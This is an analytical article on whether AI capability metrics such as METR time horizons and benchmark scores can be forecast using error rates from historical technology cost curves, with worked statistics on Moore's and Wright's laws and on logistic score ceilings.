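# Do AI capability metrics behave like historical technology performance curves?

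## Technology performance curves and AI capability metrics

A performance curve shows how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with the total amount produced. The best-known example is the number of transistors on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that this number would keep doubling at a regular pace, and for decades it did. Researchers have since collected similar data for dozens of other technologies, many unrelated to computing, and measured how large the errors would have been if forecasters had simply extended past trends.

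Developers and outside evaluators now track the test scores, game ratings and prices of artificial intelligence (AI) systems over time, along with the difficulty of the work these systems can do. Several of these series are remarkably regular, and much AI forecasting consists of extending them. Whether the history of other technologies justifies this depends on how closely their performance curves resemble the AI series.

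Historical technology curves also differ from one another. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three technologies for generating electricity. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Steady improvement is common among technologies, but forecasters cannot assume that every technology will improve steadily.

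### Exponential growth and the two laws

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at x₀ and takes a time d to double, its value at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d).

Taking base-2 logarithms gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. An exponential therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends, the doubling time changes along the curve.

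Two simple models describe how technologies improve. In Moore's law, in the generalized form that Farmer and Lafond use, the cost p of one unit changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt),

where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Solar modules have fallen in cost by about 10% a year since 1980, which makes μ about −0.105 and means that the cost halves every six and a half years or so. In Wright's law, or the experience curve, the cost depends on the cumulative production X, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

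p(X) = p₁ · X^(−b),

where p₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, for example, every doubling of cumulative production takes about 20% off the cost.

If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law reduces to Moore's law with μ = −bg, and the two laws fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only when that growth speeds up or stalls. This matters for AI because, if progress depends on effort rather than time, a straight-line trend over time will last only as long as effort keeps growing at the same rate.

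### Curves with a ceiling

Many quantities cannot grow exponentially for ever, and some have a ceiling by construction. The usual model for these is the logistic curve,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which climbs from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S. At its lower end it is almost an exponential: σ(−4) is 0.018 and σ(−3) is 0.047, about 2.6 times as much, where a true exponential would give 2.7. The curve passes 0.5 at x = 0 and then flattens, reaching 0.98 at x = 4. Someone who has seen only the lower left part of a series may therefore be unable to say whether it is exponential or logistic.

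The inverse of the logistic function is the log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%, although it covers 9 percentage points rather than 40.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that grew up in educational testing, puts the logistic function to work. It estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions together, from the pattern of successes and failures. For AI models the basic formula is

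score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, and α the steepness with which scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Take α = 1 and two models with capabilities of 1 and 3. On an easy test, with D = 0, they score 73% and 95%. On a hard one, with D = 3, they score 12% and 50%. The same difference in capability shows up as 22 percentage points on one test and 38 on the other, which is a reason to prefer C to the raw scores.

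The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every capability C and every difficulty, or if we multiply all capabilities and difficulties by ten and divide α by ten. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions, and the formula gives no meaning to the statement that one model is twice as capable as another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the difficulty scale they estimate can be shifted and rescaled in the same way.

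### The AI series

The most common AI metric is a percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Once the best models score near 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation, and attention moves to a harder one. A long record therefore has to combine several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this by using item response theory to estimate a single score for each model from many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can draw on so many benchmarks because it is not tied to any outside measure, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

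METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a series that uses a more familiar unit, time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures on a set of mostly software tasks. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes.

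Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected result of games between them. The chess record goes back decades. AI prices are what developers charge for using a model, usually in dollars per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Of all these series, compute, which is an input to AI, and prices, which are a cost, look most like the ones that historians of technology have studied. The others are attempts to measure what AI systems can do.

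### The comparison with Moore's law

The time horizon has attracted most of the comparisons. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, begins with Moore's law and then raises the question of what it would mean if METR's curve kept climbing in the same way. It reports that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, and more recently every three to four. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the newspaper that the staff had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line", and was unsure how long it would continue.

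The article puts Moore's doubling time at about a year, while Farmer and Lafond put it at two. Moore's law is the standard example of a steady trend, but Moore himself changed the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. Over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 34 million, while doubling every year multiplies it by about a quadrillion.

Steinhardt compares AI measurement with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide concentrations that began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The comparison is mainly political, since public measurement of carbon dioxide helped guide climate policy and time horizons might do the same for AI. Steinhardt also suggests that if time horizons keep doubling, agents capable of month-long tasks could arrive within a few years. A working month is about 167 hours, or about five doublings from a horizon of five hours.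 At seven months per doubling, that would take just under three years.

Nguyen and Fithian, who report both comparisons, caution that a time horizon is a statistical estimate that a better model might revise, whereas Moore's law and the Keeling Curve concern physical quantities that can be measured directly. They do not dispute the exponential growth. The method does not use release dates to fit the horizons, so it does not build the straight line into the data.

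In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 forecast that extrapolated the trend in horizons. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, in case the recent trend was faster than the long-run one, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. That judgment may be right, but the new estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from roughly the old record to more than three doublings above it.

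### The transfer claim

Cotra's percentiles were a matter of judgement. Historical technologies seem to offer something firmer, namely a record of how wrong such extrapolations usually are. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond could use experience with other technologies to put the probability that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price at roughly 5%. One would like to make statements of this kind about AI. The argument for thinking that one can, which may be called the transfer claim, runs as follows:

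1. Trends in the cost and performance of technologies have tended to persist, and forecasts that extend them have had errors of a measurable size.
2. AI capability metrics are trends of the same kind.
3. Therefore AI capability metrics will tend to persist, with errors of a similar size.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion would hold only for the most part. A few bends in an AI trend would not refute it, since Farmer and Lafond's own data contain clear breaks in trend, which they found too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts. The argument depends mostly on whether AI capability metrics are of the same kind as the technologies they studied. Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies by assuming that all of them follow the same random process, each with its own average rate of improvement and its own volatility. They used only unit costs, because costs are comparable across technologies.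 Applying their error rates to a capability metric extends that assumption to a new kind of measure. This would be justified if the metric had a meaningful unit, no artificial ceiling, enough observations, and a stable process behind the series.

A dollar per watt means the same at $256 as at $0.82, after adjusting for inflation. Similarly, a doubling or a ten-point gain on a capability metric should mean about the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A uniform error would not distort the trend. If every time horizon were too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic axis would shift upwards but keep its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. A plausible systematic error in the human working times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved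 by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks. That error would vary along the scale and could change the slope.

Time horizons measured on benchmarks may not correspond to work outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability the horizons implied by models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and Naam's figures also depend on a conversion from ECI points into hours. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than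 the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short time in which to establish this, but if the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend could continue and still be a poor guide to the work people care about.

A cost that falls exponentially never reaches its floor of zero, but a percentage score cannot rise above 100, however much the technology improves. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any task set used to measure it has a longest task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the task set, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the task set could not reliably check Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours. The full title of METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with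 "and are getting harder to measure".

Whether a record has enough observations depends partly on their number and partly on the time they span. Farmer and Lafond's series are often only 15 or 20 points long, too short to test much individually, so their statistics rely on pooling the series. METR's record is not obviously worse in number, since Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI systems to work with. But those systems fall within about seven years, which makes them weaker evidence that a trend will last than the same number of points spread over decades. Pooling AI metrics with other technologies would make up for this only if they already belong in the same group, which is the question at issue.

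The last requirement is that whatever drives the series keeps working in roughly the same way. AI is unusual because AI systems increasingly do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns this feedback. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily test the estimate. If the estimate is right, error rates from technologies that improved more steadily may be too small for AI. Acceleration is not unique to AI, though. Farmer and Lafond mention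 studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of fifty years or less.

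## How predictable past technology trends have been

The evidence that technology trends persist, and that forecasts from them miss by a measurable amount, comes largely from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of published cost records gathered by Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute. Three papers used overlapping versions of the database to measure forecast errors. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide.

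All three papers rely on hindcasting, which means fitting a model only to data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. Repeating this for every possible starting year yields many forecasts from a single series. Hindcasting also exposes models that fit the past closely but predict badly.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. Three of them were Moore's law, Wright's law and Goddard's law. Goddard's law makes cost depend on annual production, which implies that economies of scale drive progress. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

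The Nordhaus combination fitted past data well but gave large and inconsistent errors on years it had not seen, a sign of overfitting, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it. The other five laws produced 37,745 errors, each of them the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. The square root of the absolute error grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead, h:

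√|error| ≈ α + βh.

The square root of a forecast's typical absolute error, measured in base-ten logarithms, is modelled as α + βt, where t is the number of years ahead. Depending on the forecasting law, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. With α = 0.175 and β = 0.025, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.9 after twenty.

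Goddard's law did worse than the others at short horizons, and Moore's law did slightly worse than Wright's at long ones. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. The slope β ranged from about 0.007 for the most predictable technologies to 0.040 for the least, and that difference alone changes the typical ten-year error from 15% to a factor of 2.1. Beer and aluminium were among the easier technologies to predict. The average error is therefore only a rough guide to any particular technology, especially one whose predictability is unknown.

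### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues chose their error curve because it fitted the errors. Farmer and Lafond instead derived the errors from a model of how costs move. Let y be the natural logarithm of cost, so that Moore's law is a straight line with slope μ. Actual costs stray from the line, and there are two ways to allow for this. In an ordinary regression each year's deviation is temporary, and the cost tends back to the line. In a random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond found to forecast better, the deviations last:

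y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Each year the log cost changes by the drift μ plus a random shock n(t) with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. If a shortage of raw materials raises the cost by 10% this year, the expected cost in every later year is also 10% higher.

Applying the rule τ times gives the log cost τ years ahead:

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)].

A forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it from the last m yearly steps. The average step is

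μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)]/m,

because the intermediate values cancel. Only the first and last points of the record affect the estimate. The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ, and subtracting it from the outcome leaves the error:

ε = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)].

The first term is the error in the estimated trend, multiplied by the number of years over which the forecaster extends it. The second is the noise that accumulates after the forecast. Since μ̂ averages m independent shocks, its variance is K²/m, and the first term has variance τ²K²/m. The sum of τ future shocks has variance τK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

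average of ε² = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m steps. When m is small, the estimate K̂ is sometimes much too low by chance, and dividing by it makes the error look enormous. Farmer and Lafond show that ε/K̂, after division by √(τ + τ²/m), follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal one, and its variance is (m−1)/(m−3). The normalized squared error is therefore

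average of (ε/K̂)² = ((m−1)/(m−3)) · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket is noise, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m is error in the estimated trend, which shrinks as the record lengthens but grows faster than the noise as the horizon lengthens. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, of which 0.4 is trend error, and 200 for twenty years ahead, of which 160 is trend error.

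The t distribution does not depend on drift or horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from technologies that improve at very different rates. They fitted each forecast to only six years of data (m = 5), which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason was autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast decline tends to be followed by another. To allow for this, they replaced the shock n(t) with v(t) + θv(t−1), where the v terms are independent. For long records and horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1+θ)²/(1+θ²).

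Setting θ to 0.63, for a multiplier of 1.9, matched the observed errors well. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to produce this match, so the overall size of the errors does not test the model. The model's fit at all twenty horizons with a single value of θ is better evidence. The average θ across individual technologies was only about 0.25, which they could reject by comparing the whole distribution of errors with the model's. They suspect that the true θ varies between technologies, but their series are too short to show it.

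If costs follow a stable process, forecasts should improve when they use more past data. Farmer and Lafond's errors fell as they raised m, the amount of past data used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. The drop was roughly what a constant drift implies, so the older data were still informative. At long horizons, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead, but there was evidence of it beyond that, from fewer technologies.

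### Solar modules as an example

These formulas give the 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes, in which the log price fell by an average of 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15. Over the 17 years of the forecast, the log price is expected to fall by 1.7, so the central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents a watt.

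Without autocorrelation, the variance of the forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8, so future noise contributes about twice as much as error in the estimated trend. The full correction for autocorrelation, with θ = 0.63, raises this to about 47.4. The standard deviation of the log price is then 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03, so one standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The 2013 price is 1.7 log units, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast, and a normal distribution gives a 5% probability of a price at least that high. The two-standard-deviation interval runs from about 2 cents to $1.18.

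The 5% depends a good deal on the autocorrelation. The same calculation gives 3% with θ = 0.25 and 1.3% with no autocorrelation. The autocorrelation is also the only number in the forecast that comes from other technologies. Those technologies were used mainly to check that intervals calculated this way contain the outcomes about as often as they should.

A forecast with a sixtyfold range can still be useful, because experts have often done worse with more confidence. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which experience curves predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did.

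### Fast trends are noisier

Rates of improvement in the sample range from about 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment and rubber filler, to 57% a year for DNA sequencing. The selection below uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates, in which a volatility of 0.15 means yearly swings of roughly 15%.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Volatility | Volatility predicted from the rate |
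|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

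The last column comes from the straight line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to all 53 technologies, K = 0.02 − 0.76μ, which accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. Perhaps investment in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return, or perhaps faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. The fit is weaker than it looks because the technologies form two clusters. Five of them, including four kinds of computer or optical hardware, improved by 30% a year or more, while the rest improved by about 11% or less. A fit on logarithmic scales, where those five have less influence, accounts for 73% of the variation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) provides some support from outside the cost data, listing the same proportionality between noise and slope among the known facts about technical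 performance.

If the relation holds, an average error would understate the uncertainty in forecasts for a fast-improving technology. Suppose two technologies each have ten years of data, and we forecast their costs ten years ahead, ignoring autocorrelation. With a drift of −0.1 a year, the first technology's cost should fall by a factor of 2.7, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5. With a drift of −0.5, the second's should fall by a factor of about 150, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 6. The second forecast has a much larger absolute error, but it is no worse relative to the expected progress. Time horizons that double every seven months have a drift of about 1.2 a year, which is outside the range of this sample.

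### Time or production

Wright's law might have been expected to forecast much better than Moore's, since it uses information about production. Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why it need not: the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If X(t) = A · e^(gt), then t = ln(X/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

p = p₀ · (X/A)^(μ/g),

which is Wright's law with exponent b = −μ/g. Any product whose cost and cumulative production both follow exponentials will therefore obey Wright's law, whether or not experience does anything to lower the cost.

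Nagy and colleagues measured b, μ and g separately for each of their 62 technologies and found that b clustered tightly around −μ/g. This is good evidence that cumulative production usually grows exponentially. It doesn't show what causes costs to fall, because the same relationship would hold if lower prices were what made production grow.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put the two laws through the same hindcasting test, on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. In their version of Wright's law the yearly change in log cost is proportional to the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock with standard deviation σ. Writing X for those yearly changes in log cumulative production,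 the expected squared error is

σ² · [τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of past X²)].

If production grows at the same constant rate g in the past and the future, the fraction becomes (τg)²/(mg²) = τ²/m, and the formula matches the one for Moore's law. Wright's law has an advantage only if past growth in cumulative production varied enough to show how cost responds to it.

Cumulative production usually grows steadily, because adding up production over time smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows at an average rate g with volatility s, the volatility of cumulative production is about s√tanh(g/2). At 10% growth a year, this is less than a quarter of s. Clancy, in *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that cumulative output grows steadily even in markets that do not, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate in real data.

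Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law using the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. But it did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction. For solar modules, the two laws imply nearly the same rate of cost decline. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, and the Wright exponent was 0.380. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, which equals the yearly fall in log cost measured directly.

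Only sharp changes in the growth of production can separate the two laws, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between them. The Second World War supplied some, and wartime demand for weapons had little to do with their price. Production rose and then fell, so output, experience and time did not all move together (abstract of research by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, *INET Researcher Seminar*, INET Oxford). Their 2022 paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that growing experience and a time trend independent of it contributed in roughly similar proportions to the fall in American military costs.

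*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, by contrast, treats it as established that the level of effort in a field is unimportant for its rate of progress. The wartime result is more persuasive on this point because effort did not simply rise in step with time, although war production may be a poor guide to civilian technologies. If effort and time matter about equally, a trend that has been steady over time would flatten when investment slowed, but by less than Wright's law alone implies.

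### Which technologies the records contain

These base rates describe the inflation-adjusted unit cost, or in some cases the price, of products that manufacturers made for years. About three quarters of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and those series end around that year. Only a handful of the series cover computing hardware.

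Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, so a product that its makers abandoned after five years could not qualify. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) describes a similar problem in public investment, where a database of completed projects omits those that people proposed but never undertook. Lafond and colleagues say that their series come from experience curves that other researchers had chosen to publish, and warn of a "strong sample bias". They think the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production almost surely reflected such a bias in the early examples.

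Farmer and Lafond also narrowed their data from 66 technologies to the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to study improving technologies, but the test used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. A forecaster in 1965 could not have used it to exclude technologies that would later stop improving. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis with random halves of the sample, but they drew every half from the same 53 technologies.

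How much harm selection on success does depends on how the data are used. The error formula does not contain the drift, so it would apply equally to a technology whose cost followed the same kind of random walk with no trend. Selection therefore need not distort the size of the errors very much. It certainly distorts the share of technologies that improve, and it removes some of those whose trends reversed, which are the cases a forecaster would most like to know about. A sample of technologies that kept improving cannot show how likely a promising young technology is to improve for another twenty years.

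Trends may also differ between a technology's early and later years. A paper in the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) reports that the costs of pollution controls and similar equipment for power plants departed substantially from the experience curve during early deployment. Databases that require a long record tend to miss this phase or give it little weight.

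### The choice of metric and newer data

Measuring progress by unit cost is a choice. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures the performance of a computer, which has speed, storage, size and cost. The unit can also change over time. A 1950 television and a 1970 television each count as one unit, so the cost series misses the improvement in the picture. Cleaner and safer power stations cost more, which makes progress in electricity look slower. Farmer and Lafond expect series with constant units to be easier to forecast, so they regard their results as a lower bound on the forecast accuracy that is possible. That is plausible if changes in quality mostly add noise, but they had no corrected series to test it on.

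Other researchers have measured performance directly. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists annual improvement rates of 3% to 65% that Benson and Magee calculated for 28 fields of technology. The spread is about as wide as in the cost data. These rates suggest that steady improvement is not limited to manufacturing costs, but they do not come with hindcasting errors like those for costs.

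The most recent large test of technology forecasting, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), covers the adoption of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, whose use grew along S-shaped curves. Its point forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and starting from 5% of the eventual level. This is impressive because S-curves level off, which a simple exponential can't capture. But the 5% point can be identified only in hindsight, once the eventual level is known, and all 120 technologies did spread. The uncertainty is much larger when the same method is used to forecast the future. Its 90% interval for solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

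Recent work on experience curves has also questioned what forecasters should count as experience. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that new technologies often have too few installations to yield a curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen by splitting water, compares two defensible assumptions: that all manufacturers learn from a single worldwide total, or that different designs, regions and components each learn partly on their own. Even with the same learning rate, the two assumptions lead to materially different forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's error bars do not include this uncertainty, because their method uses no measure of experience, only a cost series and the assumption that its drift will continue.

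## Benchmark percentages and scales that end at 100%

A model that correctly answers 60% of a benchmark's questions cannot double its score. This ceiling distorts a trend well before the score nears 100%, and the item response formula shows how large the distortion is.

### How steady progress becomes an S-curve

Suppose that capability C grows by r units a month, and write s for the score σ(α(C − D)). The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so the score changes at the rate

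ds/dt = αr · s(1 − s).

Dividing by s gives the proportional growth rate, αr(1 − s). Near the bottom of the scale this is almost constant, and the score doubles about every ln 2/(αr) months, like an exponential. At a score of 50% the growth rate has halved, and at 90% it is a tenth of what it was, although C has risen steadily throughout. The time a score needs to double from s to 2s is

ln(2(1 − s)/(1 − 2s))/(αr).

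That comes to 0.81/(αr) from a score of 10% and 1.79/(αr) from 40%, and it grows without limit as s approaches 50%.

In percentage points, the score rises fastest at 50%, where it gains αr/4 a month. Its log-odds rise at a constant rate of αr a month. A score of 10% has log-odds of −ln 9 and a score of 90% has log-odds of +ln 9, so going from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9/(αr) months, or about 4.4/(αr). These formulas depend only on the product αr, so we cannot tell from scores on a single test whether capability is growing quickly or the test's scores rise steeply with capability.

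### Difficulty, guessing and faulty questions

A benchmark's steepness depends largely on how much its questions differ in difficulty. If each question has steepness a, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation w, the average score has a steepness of roughly

α ≈ a/√(1 + 0.35a²w²).

With a = 1 and no spread in question difficulty, α is 1. With a spread of w = 3, α is about half, and the score takes twice as long to rise from 10% to 90% at the same rate of progress in capability. If the questions were spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, the score would rise in nearly a straight line through the middle of the scale.

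Question difficulties can also cluster. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10, with a = 1. As capability rises from 3 to 7, the score rises only from 47.7% to 52.3%, because models already get most of the easy half right and still get most of the hard half wrong. Anyone looking only at the score would see a plateau. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a general process in which easy questions stop separating models first, so the share of questions that are still informative shrinks as a benchmark ages.

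Guessing raises the bottom of the scale and faulty questions lower the top. If guesswork alone earns a score g, and the best attainable score is u, the formula becomes

s = g + (u − g) · σ(α(C − D)),

and the log-odds that follow capability are ln((s − g)/(u − s)). On a test with four options per question, g is 25%. A rise from 30% to 40% looks like 0.44 units of ordinary log-odds, but after the correction it is 1.25. Faulty questions have a similar effect at the other end. If 5% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a rise from 90% to 93% is worth 0.95 units rather than the apparent 0.39. Without the correction, steady progress would seem to stall at log-odds of about 2.9.

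Faults of this kind are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language benchmarks. It defines these problems broadly and includes some that raise scores, such as test questions that leaked into training data. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, has tests that reject working solutions.

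### ARC-AGI-2 in log-odds

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of whether real scores follow the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The answer is a whole grid, so guessing scores close to 0%. The ceiling should be close to 100%, because *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task.

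François Chollet and colleagues reported the first score in the table, 3% for OpenAI's o3, in May 2025. The scores from November 2025 to April 2026 come from There's An AI For That, a website that collects benchmark results, and the last two come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The final column shows what the score would have been if log-odds had followed a straight line from the first row (dated to mid-May) to the last.

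| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds | Score on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | −3.48 | 3% |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | −0.51 | 24% |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 0.17 | 28% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 43% |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 1.21 | 47% |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | 1.61 | 51% |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 1.73 | 65% |
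| 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 2.35 | 94% |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 3.13 | 95.8% |

Log-odds rose by 6.6 in 18 months, or 0.37 a month. At that rate, a score would take about a year to go from 10% to 90%. The rise slowed from about 0.53 a month until early March 2026 to 0.18 a month afterwards.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the bend. Each evaluation set has only 120 tasks, and a single task has a larger effect near the top of the scale, where going from 115 correct answers to 116 adds 0.23 units, compared with 0.03 in the middle. Even so, the standard error on each of the two rates is only about 0.06. A hidden ceiling would explain part of the bend. If 3% of the tasks were impossible to get right, the later rate would be 0.30 rather than 0.18, but the human results make that many bad tasks improbable. The last tasks may simply be much harder than the rest,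 so that difficulty is not distributed as the logistic curve assumes.

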